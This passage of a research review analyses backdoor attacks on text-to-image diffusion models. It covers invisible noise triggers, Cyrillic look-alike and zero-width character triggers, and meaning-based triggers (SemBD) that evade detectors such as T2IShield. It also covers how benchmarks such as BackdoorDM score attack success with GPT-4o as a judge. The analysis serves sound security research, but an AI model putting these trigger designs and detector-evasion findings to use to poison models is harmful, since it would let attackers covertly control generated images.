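Under this limit, if UIBDiffusion's trigger had shifted the noise by 1.80, the l2 norm in the table, a model with a 99% success rate would also have produced the target for at least 70% of ordinary noise. Even with twice that shift, it would have done so for 10%. Such leaks are very unlikely because Han and colleagues found an FID close to a clean model's, so the trigger must have been stronger in the noise than in the images they measured. They also mention that triggered noise gave black images in models trained without poisoned data, which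 again suggests a large shift. Their norms therefore measure how visible the trigger is to someone inspecting the poisoned training images, not how faint it is in the noise.

### Does an invisible trigger work less well?

Lin and colleagues compared InviBackdoor with BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion in the same test, and it had the worst MSE and FID. Its average MSE was 0.095, compared with 0.02 to 0.07 for the others, and its FID was 58.19, compared with 13.50 to 19.71. The developers of InviBackdoor and UIBDiffusion reported much better results on the same dataset, CIFAR-10.

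| | InviBackdoor, benchmark | InviBackdoor, from scratch | InviBackdoor, fine-tuned | UIBDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested by | Lin and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
| Target | Cat | Hat | – | Shoe |
| Poison rate | 10% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Training | about 9 hours | 400 passes, about 3 days | 30 passes | 50 passes, fine-tuned |
| Average MSE | 0.095 | 0.0031 | 0.00003 | 0.0027 |
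| FID | 58.19 | 11.76 | 8.22 | 19.07 |
| Clean model's FID | – | 12.80 | – | 20.34 |

In the two cases with a clean model's FID from the same tests, the backdoored model did slightly better than the clean one.

Training time may explain much of the gap. At the speed Li and colleagues reported, nine hours would cover only about 50 of their 400 passes through the data. This is a rough estimate because the two teams used different graphics processors. A model trained from scratch that briefly would probably produce poor images even without a backdoor, but a model fine-tuned for the same time should have done well, judging by Li and colleagues' results after 30 passes. It is also somewhat unclear what the benchmark tested, because Lin and colleagues list a grey box as InviBackdoor's trigger and then describe the trigger as invisible.

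In their defence tests, Elijah's removal procedure, which includes some retraining, lowered the InviBackdoor model's FID by 39.26 points to about 19, close to the other attacks, but did not change the MSE. The backdoor was apparently still there, so the poor picture quality was not a necessary result of having it.

InviBackdoor's MSE of 0.095 suggests that the backdoor often failed. Triggered outputs from BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion models treated with Elijah had average MSEs of about 0.36 and 0.16 from the cat image. If InviBackdoor's failed outputs were as far from the cat image as these were, and its other outputs matched it exactly, between a quarter and three-fifths of its outputs failed.

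Han and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by training UIBDiffusion and VillanDiffusion with the same settings. At a poison rate of 5%, UIBDiffusion had an ASR of 100% and VillanDiffusion 56%. The advantage was limited to low poison rates, since both had an average SSIM of 0.99 from 10% upwards. When they used an older type of faint pattern in the same procedure, the ASR was only 43.75%. They attributed this to the pattern's weak effect on the noise.

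A trigger can be too weak to work, but there is no good evidence that being invisible to people makes an attack worse. However, the favourable results come from the teams that designed the attacks, and the only independent test found the opposite. Repeating that test with those teams' training schedule would show which result holds.

### Look-alike and invisible characters

A person reading a prompt cannot see that a Cyrillic "o" has replaced a Latin one, or that the text contains a zero-width character. A program can detect both from their character codes. One defence in the benchmark by Lin and colleagues replaces non-Latin look-alikes with Latin letters before the model receives the prompt. Rejecting all unusual characters would be a cruder solution because it would also block legitimate prompts, including those in Russian or Greek and those with scripts or emoji that need zero-width characters.

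A look-alike letter can also affect the picture in ways the attacker did not intend. When the target was a black-and-white style, the Rickrolling attack had a lower preservation rate than BadT2I, meaning that less of the requested scene survived. Lin and colleagues suspect this is because the foreign letter alters the words it appears in.

A trigger can also consist of ordinary words, such as "latte coffee" in the text-to-image version of VillanDiffusion. Neither a reader nor a program that checks characters would notice anything odd, but anyone who wanted a picture of a latte might activate the backdoor.

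### A meaning as the trigger

*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes SemBD, an attack triggered by a meaning instead of a set of words. The trigger is a combination of subject, action, object and scene, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden. "Kitty" and "backyard" work as well as "cat" and "garden", so a defender cannot find the trigger by trying one word after another.

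The test used 100 paraphrases of the trigger sentences, written by a language model and not used in training. Their CLIP similarity to the original sentences ranged from 0.65 to 0.94, and all 100 activated the backdoor in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Over five pairs of triggers and targets, the average attack success rate was 99.94% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.63% on the larger Stable Diffusion XL.

Chen and colleagues also measured the false trigger rate, the share of prompts with an incomplete or merely similar meaning that activated the backdoor.

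| Prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|
| Subject missing | 7.0% | 37.8% |
| Action missing | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| Object missing | 3.0% | 0% |
| Scene missing | 17.8% | 30.0% |
| Two elements missing | 0% | 2.0% |
| Similar meaning | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Unrelated | 0% | 0% |

They reported lower overall rates elsewhere, 3.04% and 5.72%, but measured those on fragments of trigger sentences, like the fragments they had used in training to prevent false activations. The rates in the table are more relevant to real use, because people write whole prompts.

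The trigger attracts no attention because people might ordinarily write it, but that also means they can activate it by accident. Anyone who asks for a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden will get the attacker's picture, as will some people who leave out the garden. Rawat and colleagues' condition for perfect stealth is that ordinary inputs never include the trigger, so a trigger defined by its meaning can satisfy it only if nobody ever asks for the scene. An attacker can make accidents rarer by choosing an unusual scene, but a prompt for it would then look less ordinary.

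Chen and colleagues measured stealth by how often detectors flagged triggered prompts. They compared targets that had several related objects to targets that had only one, and ran the same detectors on a clean model. One version of T2IShield examines single prompts, and the other compares distributions.

| Detector | Clean model | SemBD, several objects | SemBD, one object | VillanDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
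| NaviT2I | 9.8% | 12.0% | 34.0% | 99.0% |
| UFID | 18.7% | 20.1% | 15.7% | 85.8% |
| T2IShield, single prompts | 11.4% | 25.8% | 100% | 96.7% |
| T2IShield, distributions | 5.4% | 2.0% | 98.0% | 68.5% |

When the target contained several objects, three of the four detectors flagged SemBD about as often as the clean model, or less often, so their apparent detections were probably mostly false alarms. Only the single-prompt version of T2IShield did clearly better, and it still missed about three-quarters of the triggered prompts.

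With a single object in the target, both versions of T2IShield detected almost every triggered prompt. The single-prompt version was only 80.4% accurate, and since it missed no triggers, all of its errors were false alarms. The trigger type was the same in both tests, so SemBD's success against T2IShield came from the target. T2IShield looks for similar attention maps, and a picture of several objects produces more varied maps.

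A buyer would find little wrong with the SemBD model's ordinary output. Its FID was 23.83, slightly better than the clean model's 24.49, although its CLIP score on ordinary prompts fell from 26.44 to 25.32. Someone with a copy of the original model could see more of a difference, because the LPIPS between the two models' pictures was 0.33, compared with 0.19 for EvilEdit. The viewer may be the most likely to notice SemBD, because the target replaces the scene in the prompt. A person who asked for a cat and a butterfly would see a picture of something else.

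## Multimodal judges and the first shared benchmark, 2025–2026

By 2025, researchers had published many success rates for backdoors in image generators, but they had each defined success for their own attacks, using different classifiers, CLIP scores and thresholds.

Lin and colleagues built the BackdoorDM benchmark to test attacks under shared conditions. It covers nine attacks: BadDiffusion, TrojDiff, VillanDiffusion, InviBackdoor, Rickrolling, BadT2I, Personalization, EvilEdit and BiBadDiff. It also includes four defences, among them Elijah, and three tools for visualising what happens inside a backdoored model. For fixed target images, they kept the MSE. For text-to-image targets with no single correct picture, they used OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o as a multimodal judge. A multimodal judge is a language model that takes images as input and answers questions about them.

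### Yes-or-no questions about a picture

The judge's procedure has three steps:

1. Extract from the prompt the things that the picture should show.
2. Ask a yes-or-no question about each of them. If the prompt contained the trigger, also ask about the target.
3. Calculate the share of questions with the answer yes.

This gives three rates:

- **Attack success rate (ASR):** the share of triggered pictures in which the judge finds the target.
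- **Preservation rate:** the share of yes answers to questions about the rest of the prompt, in triggered pictures.
- **Accuracy:** the share of yes answers to questions about the whole prompt, in pictures without the trigger.

Suppose a backdoor is meant to turn dogs into cats, and the prompt is "a dog with a ball on the grass beside a bench". The things to check are the dog, the ball, the grass and the bench. Without the trigger, the model draws everything except the bench, so its accuracy on this prompt is 3/4, or 75%. With the trigger, it draws a cat with a ball on the grass, again without a bench. The attack has succeeded, and the preservation rate is 2/3, or 67%, because the dog is no longer on the list.

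The table adds three other pictures that the triggered prompt might produce. It covers the case where the only question about the target is "Is there a cat?"

| Triggered picture | Success? | Preservation |
|---|---|---|
| A cat with a ball on the grass | Yes | 67% |
| A cat against a plain background | Yes | 0% |
| A dog with a ball on the grass beside a bench | No | 100% |
| A cat and a dog with a ball on the grass beside a bench | Yes | 100% |

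Over these four pictures, the ASR is 75% and the preservation rate is 67%, yet none of them shows exactly what the attacker wanted, a cat with a ball on the grass beside a bench. An evaluator cannot tell from the two averages how often a picture met both aims at once, and would have to count the pictures that contain the cat, ball, grass and bench but no dog.

Accuracy is the closest equivalent so far to a classifier's clean accuracy, because the prompt specifies the things a correct picture should contain.

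### Turning dogs into cats

The clearest test of the new measures was a backdoor meant to make the model draw a cat when the prompt asked for a dog. The results below are for Stable Diffusion 1.5. All the benchmark figures in this section come from the version of the benchmark that Lin and colleagues released in February 2025.

| Attack | ASR | Preservation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 96.8% | 5.5% |
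| EvilEdit | 61.1% | 85.25% |
| BadT2I | 40.3% | 82.19% |

Rickrolling has by far the highest ASR, but it produced a cat by discarding nearly everything else in the prompt. A person who asked for a dog with a ball would usually have received a cat without the ball.

The preservation rate is low because the researchers used the version of Rickrolling that replaces the whole prompt with a hidden one, here "A photo of a cat". The 5.5% rate therefore indicates success if the attacker wants to override the prompt and failure if the attacker wants to swap one animal for another, but a single ASR column doesn't distinguish between these aims.

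The preservation rate also has a weakness, because an attack that fails can still score well on it. If the trigger does nothing, the model draws the dog, the ball and the grass as usual, so the ASR is zero but the preservation rate is as high as for a clean model. BadT2I failed on 59.7% of its pictures, which probably raised its preservation rate.

Simple arithmetic limits how much they can have helped. Let p be the share of the other content that EvilEdit kept in its successful pictures. Even if its failures, 38.9% of the total, kept everything, the overall rate of 85.25% requires

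0.611p + 0.389 ≥ 0.8525

so p is at least 76%. For BadT2I, the same calculation gives at least 56%. For Rickrolling, the successful pictures can have kept at most 5.5/96.8, or 5.7%. These limits assume that the preservation rate covers all triggered pictures and gives each the same weight. They confirm that EvilEdit's successes usually kept most of the scene, while leaving more doubt about BadT2I's.

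The ranking of the three attacks depends on the measure. The last two rows of the next table use FID and LPIPS scores for ordinary prompts.

| Measure | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | Rickrolling | EvilEdit | BadT2I |
| Preservation rate | EvilEdit | BadT2I | Rickrolling |
| FID | EvilEdit | BadT2I | Rickrolling |
| LPIPS | Rickrolling | EvilEdit | BadT2I |

EvilEdit beats BadT2I on every measure, so it ranks higher regardless of which measure matters most. Rickrolling ranks either first or last, depending on what the attacker wants to achieve and whether the user has a clean copy of the model for comparison.

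### Two evaluators, two success rates

Lin and colleagues also calculated ASR with an ImageNet classifier, as Wang and colleagues had for EvilEdit, and got much lower results.

| Attack | ASR, ImageNet classifier | ASR, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| EvilEdit | 37.1% | 61.1% |
| BadT2I | 24.8% | 40.3% |

If both evaluators scored the same images, their results must have differed on at least 24% of EvilEdit's images and 15.5% of BadT2I's. Either the classifier missed many cats or GPT-4o falsely detected them.

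The results better fit the first explanation, that the classifier missed cats. If it made no false detections, it found 61% of the cats GPT-4o reported for EvilEdit and 62% for BadT2I, so missing about four cats in ten would explain both results. If instead the classifier was right and GPT-4o reported too many cats, GPT-4o wrongly reported one in 38% of EvilEdit's failures but only 21% of BadT2I's. These rates could differ if, for example, EvilEdit's failures more often showed an animal halfway between a dog and a cat, but that requires an extra assumption.

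A classifier could plausibly miss cats for at least two reasons. ImageNet has no "cat" category, only several kinds such as tabby and Siamese, so the evaluator has to decide which labels to accept. The classifier also gives each picture only one top label. "Park bench" and "tennis ball" are both ImageNet categories, so it may label a picture of a cat on a bench "park bench".

The zebra test by Wang and colleagues avoided both problems because its prompt asked only for the animal and ImageNet has a single category for zebras. EvilEdit's ASR, measured with an ImageNet classifier, was 100% in that test and 37.1% in the shared benchmark. Until the effects of the target, the prompts and the evaluator are separated, this gap is weak evidence of how reliable the attack is.

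### Targets that leave the prompt intact

Replacing a dog with a cat conflicts with the prompt because it removes something the user asked for. But the model can draw everything the user asked for and still add a patch in the corner, so a patch attack can in principle reach 100% on both ASR and preservation.

BadT2I came close with a patch, although it had the lowest ASR of the three attacks that turned dogs into cats. BiBadDiff, the other patch attack in the benchmark, did much worse.

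| Attack | Target | ASR | Preservation rate | Accuracy without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | Patch | 99.6% | 89.69% | 84.51% |
| BiBadDiff | Patch | 34.1% | 25.72% | 19.48% |
| BadT2I | Dog to cat | 40.3% | 82.19% | 83.94% |
| Rickrolling | Hidden prompt | 96.8% | 5.5% | 83.41% |

The preservation rate can be misleading without the accuracy. BiBadDiff's preservation rate was only 25.72%, but the model showed less than a fifth of what ordinary prompts described, so it was already producing the wrong content without the trigger. With Rickrolling, the score fell from 83.41% without the trigger to 5.5% with it, so the trigger is clearly responsible for the drop.

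Accuracy is only a rough baseline, however. BadT2I's patch model preserved 89.69% of the content of triggered prompts but only 84.51% of the content of ordinary ones. A patch in the corner is unlikely to help the model draw the rest of the picture, so the two sets of prompts or questions probably differed in difficulty. Using the same prompts and questions with and without the trigger would remove this problem.

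The other three accuracy scores in the table lie within about one percentage point of each other. This suggests that none of those attacks did much general damage, but the main results don't include a clean model to confirm it. The shortfall of about 16 points from a perfect score may simply reflect the limits of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which often leaves out part of a complicated prompt.

A style target also leaves the prompt's objects in place. When the target was a black-and-white photo, Lin and colleagues used the version of Rickrolling that adds an attribute to the user's prompt instead of replacing the prompt. A preservation rate near zero would be a failure for this target, although it was the intended result for the hidden prompt.

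### Adding objects

The benchmark's questions can miss its fifth type of target, an added object. When the backdoor built by Lin and colleagues makes a generator draw three dogs instead of one, the judge answers yes to "Is there a dog?" with or without the trigger. To measure success, an evaluator has to ask how many dogs there are, so the result depends on how well the judge can count. Clean generators also draw the wrong number of objects, so the evaluator has to subtract the rate at which this happens without the trigger.

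The preservation rate cannot detect additions either, because it falls only when something from the prompt is missing. A picture could contain the dog, the ball, the grass, the bench and a shoe advertisement, and still score 100%. To detect additions, the evaluator could ask the judge to list everything in the picture and compare that list with the prompt. Clean generators also add unrequested objects, so the evaluator would need to know how often they do.

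### How far to trust the judge

GPT-4o was the newest and least tested part of the benchmark. In the February 2025 version, Lin and colleagues reported no comparison with human raters and no repeat run.

Their results provide a partial check. A judge biased towards yes would raise all three rates. But Rickrolling's pictures contain almost nothing from the user's prompt, and GPT-4o answered yes to only 5.5% of the questions about them. Some of those answers must have been correct, because the attack failed on 3.2% of the pictures and a picture of a cat may include grass that the user also asked for. GPT-4o therefore rarely answered that an object was present when it was missing.

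This check covers ordinary objects in pictures of cats. It does not test how the judge handles a malformed animal, a small patch or a doubtful style, and it cannot measure how often the judge misses objects that are present.

A small sample would be enough to check GPT-4o's judgments against human labels. If two people labelled 200 pictures and GPT-4o agreed with them on 90%, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. The sample would be especially useful if it included pictures on which GPT-4o and the ImageNet classifier disagreed, since those account for the whole gap between the two success rates. Logs of GPT-4o's evaluations are available with the benchmark's trained models, so other researchers could start from its existing answers.

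A language model used as a judge can answer the same question differently on two occasions. If 4% of answers change at random and equally often in each direction, the verdict on a single picture becomes less certain, but the average over 1,000 pictures barely changes. An update to the model is a bigger concern because it could make the judge consistently stricter or more lenient, which would shift every later score.

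OpenAI can also withdraw GPT-4o, and nobody could then score a new attack on exactly the same scale. The final abstract of Lin and colleagues refers to a "multimodal large language model" without naming GPT-4o, which presents the method as independent of any one judge, but the published scores depend on GPT-4o. Researchers who change the judge would have to rescore the old images, which is possible only if someone has kept them.

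Averaging the answers also gives credit for easy questions. If a prompt asks for a surgeon holding a scalpel in a bright room with a table, a picture of an empty bright room with a table scores half, even though the surgeon and scalpel, its main subject, are missing. Prompts with many background details will tend to have higher preservation rates. An evaluator could give the main subject more weight or apply a stricter measure by reporting the share of pictures in which everything survived.

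Asking about one thing at a time also misses the relationships between things. If the prompt asks for a dog on a bench and the triggered model draws a cat under the bench, the judge answers yes for both the cat and the bench. It would need another question to check where the cat is.

### The same attacks on Stable Diffusion 2.0

Lin and colleagues repeated some of their tests on a later version of the generator. Rickrolling became less reliable.

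| Generator | ASR | Preservation rate | Accuracy without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 96.8% | 5.5% | 83.41% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 83.7% | 8.53% | 85.19% |

The preservation rate reveals something about the failures on the newer model. The attack failed on 16.3% of the pictures. If the trigger had simply done nothing in those cases, they should have kept about 85% of the prompt's content, and this alone would have produced a preservation rate of about 14%. The actual rate was 8.53%. Even if the successful pictures kept nothing at all, the failed ones kept on average no more than

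8.53 / 16.3 = 52%

In many failures, then, the trigger probably removed much of the requested scene without producing a cat. Such a picture counts as a failure under ASR, but the user would still notice that something was wrong.

The patch results for Stable Diffusion 2.0, the newer model, are harder to interpret. BadT2I's ASR appears to fall from 99.6% to 67.7%, and its preservation rate from 89.69% to 67.09%, while its accuracy rises to 90.85%. But the results for textual inversion, which has a different target, also include 67.7% and 67.09%, and two unrelated attacks are unlikely to match on both measures. One pair may be a copying error, so the apparent fall is weak evidence that patches work less well on the newer model.

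### Stable Diffusion 3 and its three text encoders

In March 2026, Chen, Jeong and colleagues tested a larger change of generator. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has one text encoder, while Stable Diffusion 3 has three: CLIP-L and CLIP-G, both from the CLIP family, and T5-XXL, a much larger language model. All three pass their encodings of the prompt to the part that generates the image. If only one has a backdoor, the other two still encode what the user asked for.

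The researchers applied the training method from Rickrolling to every combination of encoders and looked for the smallest combination that worked as well as all three together. The trigger was again a Cyrillic "o".

| Target | Examples | Evaluator | Smallest combination | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden prompt | "Cat on the table", "A white teapot" | Yes-or-no question | All three | 97.8% |
| Object | Dog to bird, cup or banana | Trained classifier | CLIP-G | 100% |
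| Style | Van Gogh, pencil sketch, pixel art | Trained classifier | Both CLIP encoders | 99.6% |
| Action | "Pointing" to "holding" or "kissing" | Yes-or-no question | Both CLIP encoders | 76% |

This pattern may arise partly because the attacks change different amounts of the prompt. When the target is an object, the clean and backdoored encoders represent the same prompt except for one word, while with a hidden prompt they represent two unrelated scenes. With backdoors in both CLIP encoders but not in T5-XXL, the hidden prompt succeeded only 70% of the time.

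Even that 70% may include images that mix the hidden prompt with the user's. Chen, Jeong and colleagues judged a hidden prompt by asking a question of the form "Is there a white teapot?" The answer would be yes even if the clean T5-XXL encoder kept the user's street scene and the other two encoders added a teapot to it, although the attacker wanted the street to disappear. A preservation rate would show how often the street remained, and here a lower rate would be better for the attacker.

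The question in the action test was whether the person was performing the target action on "the animal". The species was deliberately left out so that mistakes about whether the animal was a dog would not affect the score. A picture of someone holding a goat would therefore also count, although the prompt specified a dog.

Actions had the lowest success rate, and adding T5-XXL did not raise it above 76%. The researchers suggested that relationships between people and animals depend partly on how the model draws the picture, not just on the text. An evaluator that is poor at recognising actions would also lower the score. The clean model's ASR of exactly 0% for actions is surprising, because "touching" was one of the targets and a clean model asked for a boy pointing at a dog could easily draw him touching it.

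The study used BLIP-VQA as its question-answering model. Researchers can keep a copy and run it themselves, so they can repeat the test with the same judge, which they can't do with a commercial service. But the study reported no comparison between BLIP-VQA and human raters for these pictures, so the scores could be wrong in the same way each time.

The backdoors had little effect on the usual measures of ordinary output. Across all combinations and targets, the FID was between 24.34 and 26.04, compared with 24.46 for the clean model. Hidden prompts tended to raise the FID most. A lighter version of the attack trained fewer than 0.2% as many parameters as the three encoders contain. Its ASRs were 99% for hidden prompts and objects, 100% for styles and 77% for actions.

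For hidden prompts and styles, Chen, Jeong and colleagues used only 50 captions from MS-COCO. On Stable Diffusion XL, a model with two CLIP encoders, their lighter attack scored 94.23% for a hidden prompt and Rickrolling scored 90.38%. These percentages match 49 and 47 successes out of 52, so the apparent advantage is about two pictures.

### One attack on two generators

Larger gaps appeared when the same study compared object attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL, using the same type of trained classifier for both.

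| Attack | ASR, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | ASR, Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 99% | 98% |
| EvilEdit | 100% | 46% |
| Personalization | 92% | 6% |

A sample of about 50 images is enough to establish drops of 54 and 86 percentage points. The drops could be due to the newer model's design, or to settings that the attacks' developers chose for the older model and nobody adjusted.

Rickrolling's preservation rate of only 5.5% in the benchmark results from the hidden prompt that Lin and colleagues chose, and a different target text can apparently avoid the problem. Chen, Jeong and colleagues trained Rickrolling to replace only the object and keep the rest of the prompt. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, its pictures had a CLIP score of 24.20 with the full target text, compared with 24.17 for a clean model. The rest of the scene therefore probably survived, although CLIP scores are a weak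 test of this.

EvilEdit scored 100% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in this study and 61.1% in the benchmark, which used different prompts and evaluators. Chen, Jeong and colleagues had ChatGPT write prompts with one object in a simple setting, such as "a dog on the sofa", because they considered ordinary MS-COCO captions too generic or noisy for testing a particular object. Simple prompts make it easier to see whether the backdoor works at all, but they are a weaker test of how it behaves when a user asks for a crowded scene.
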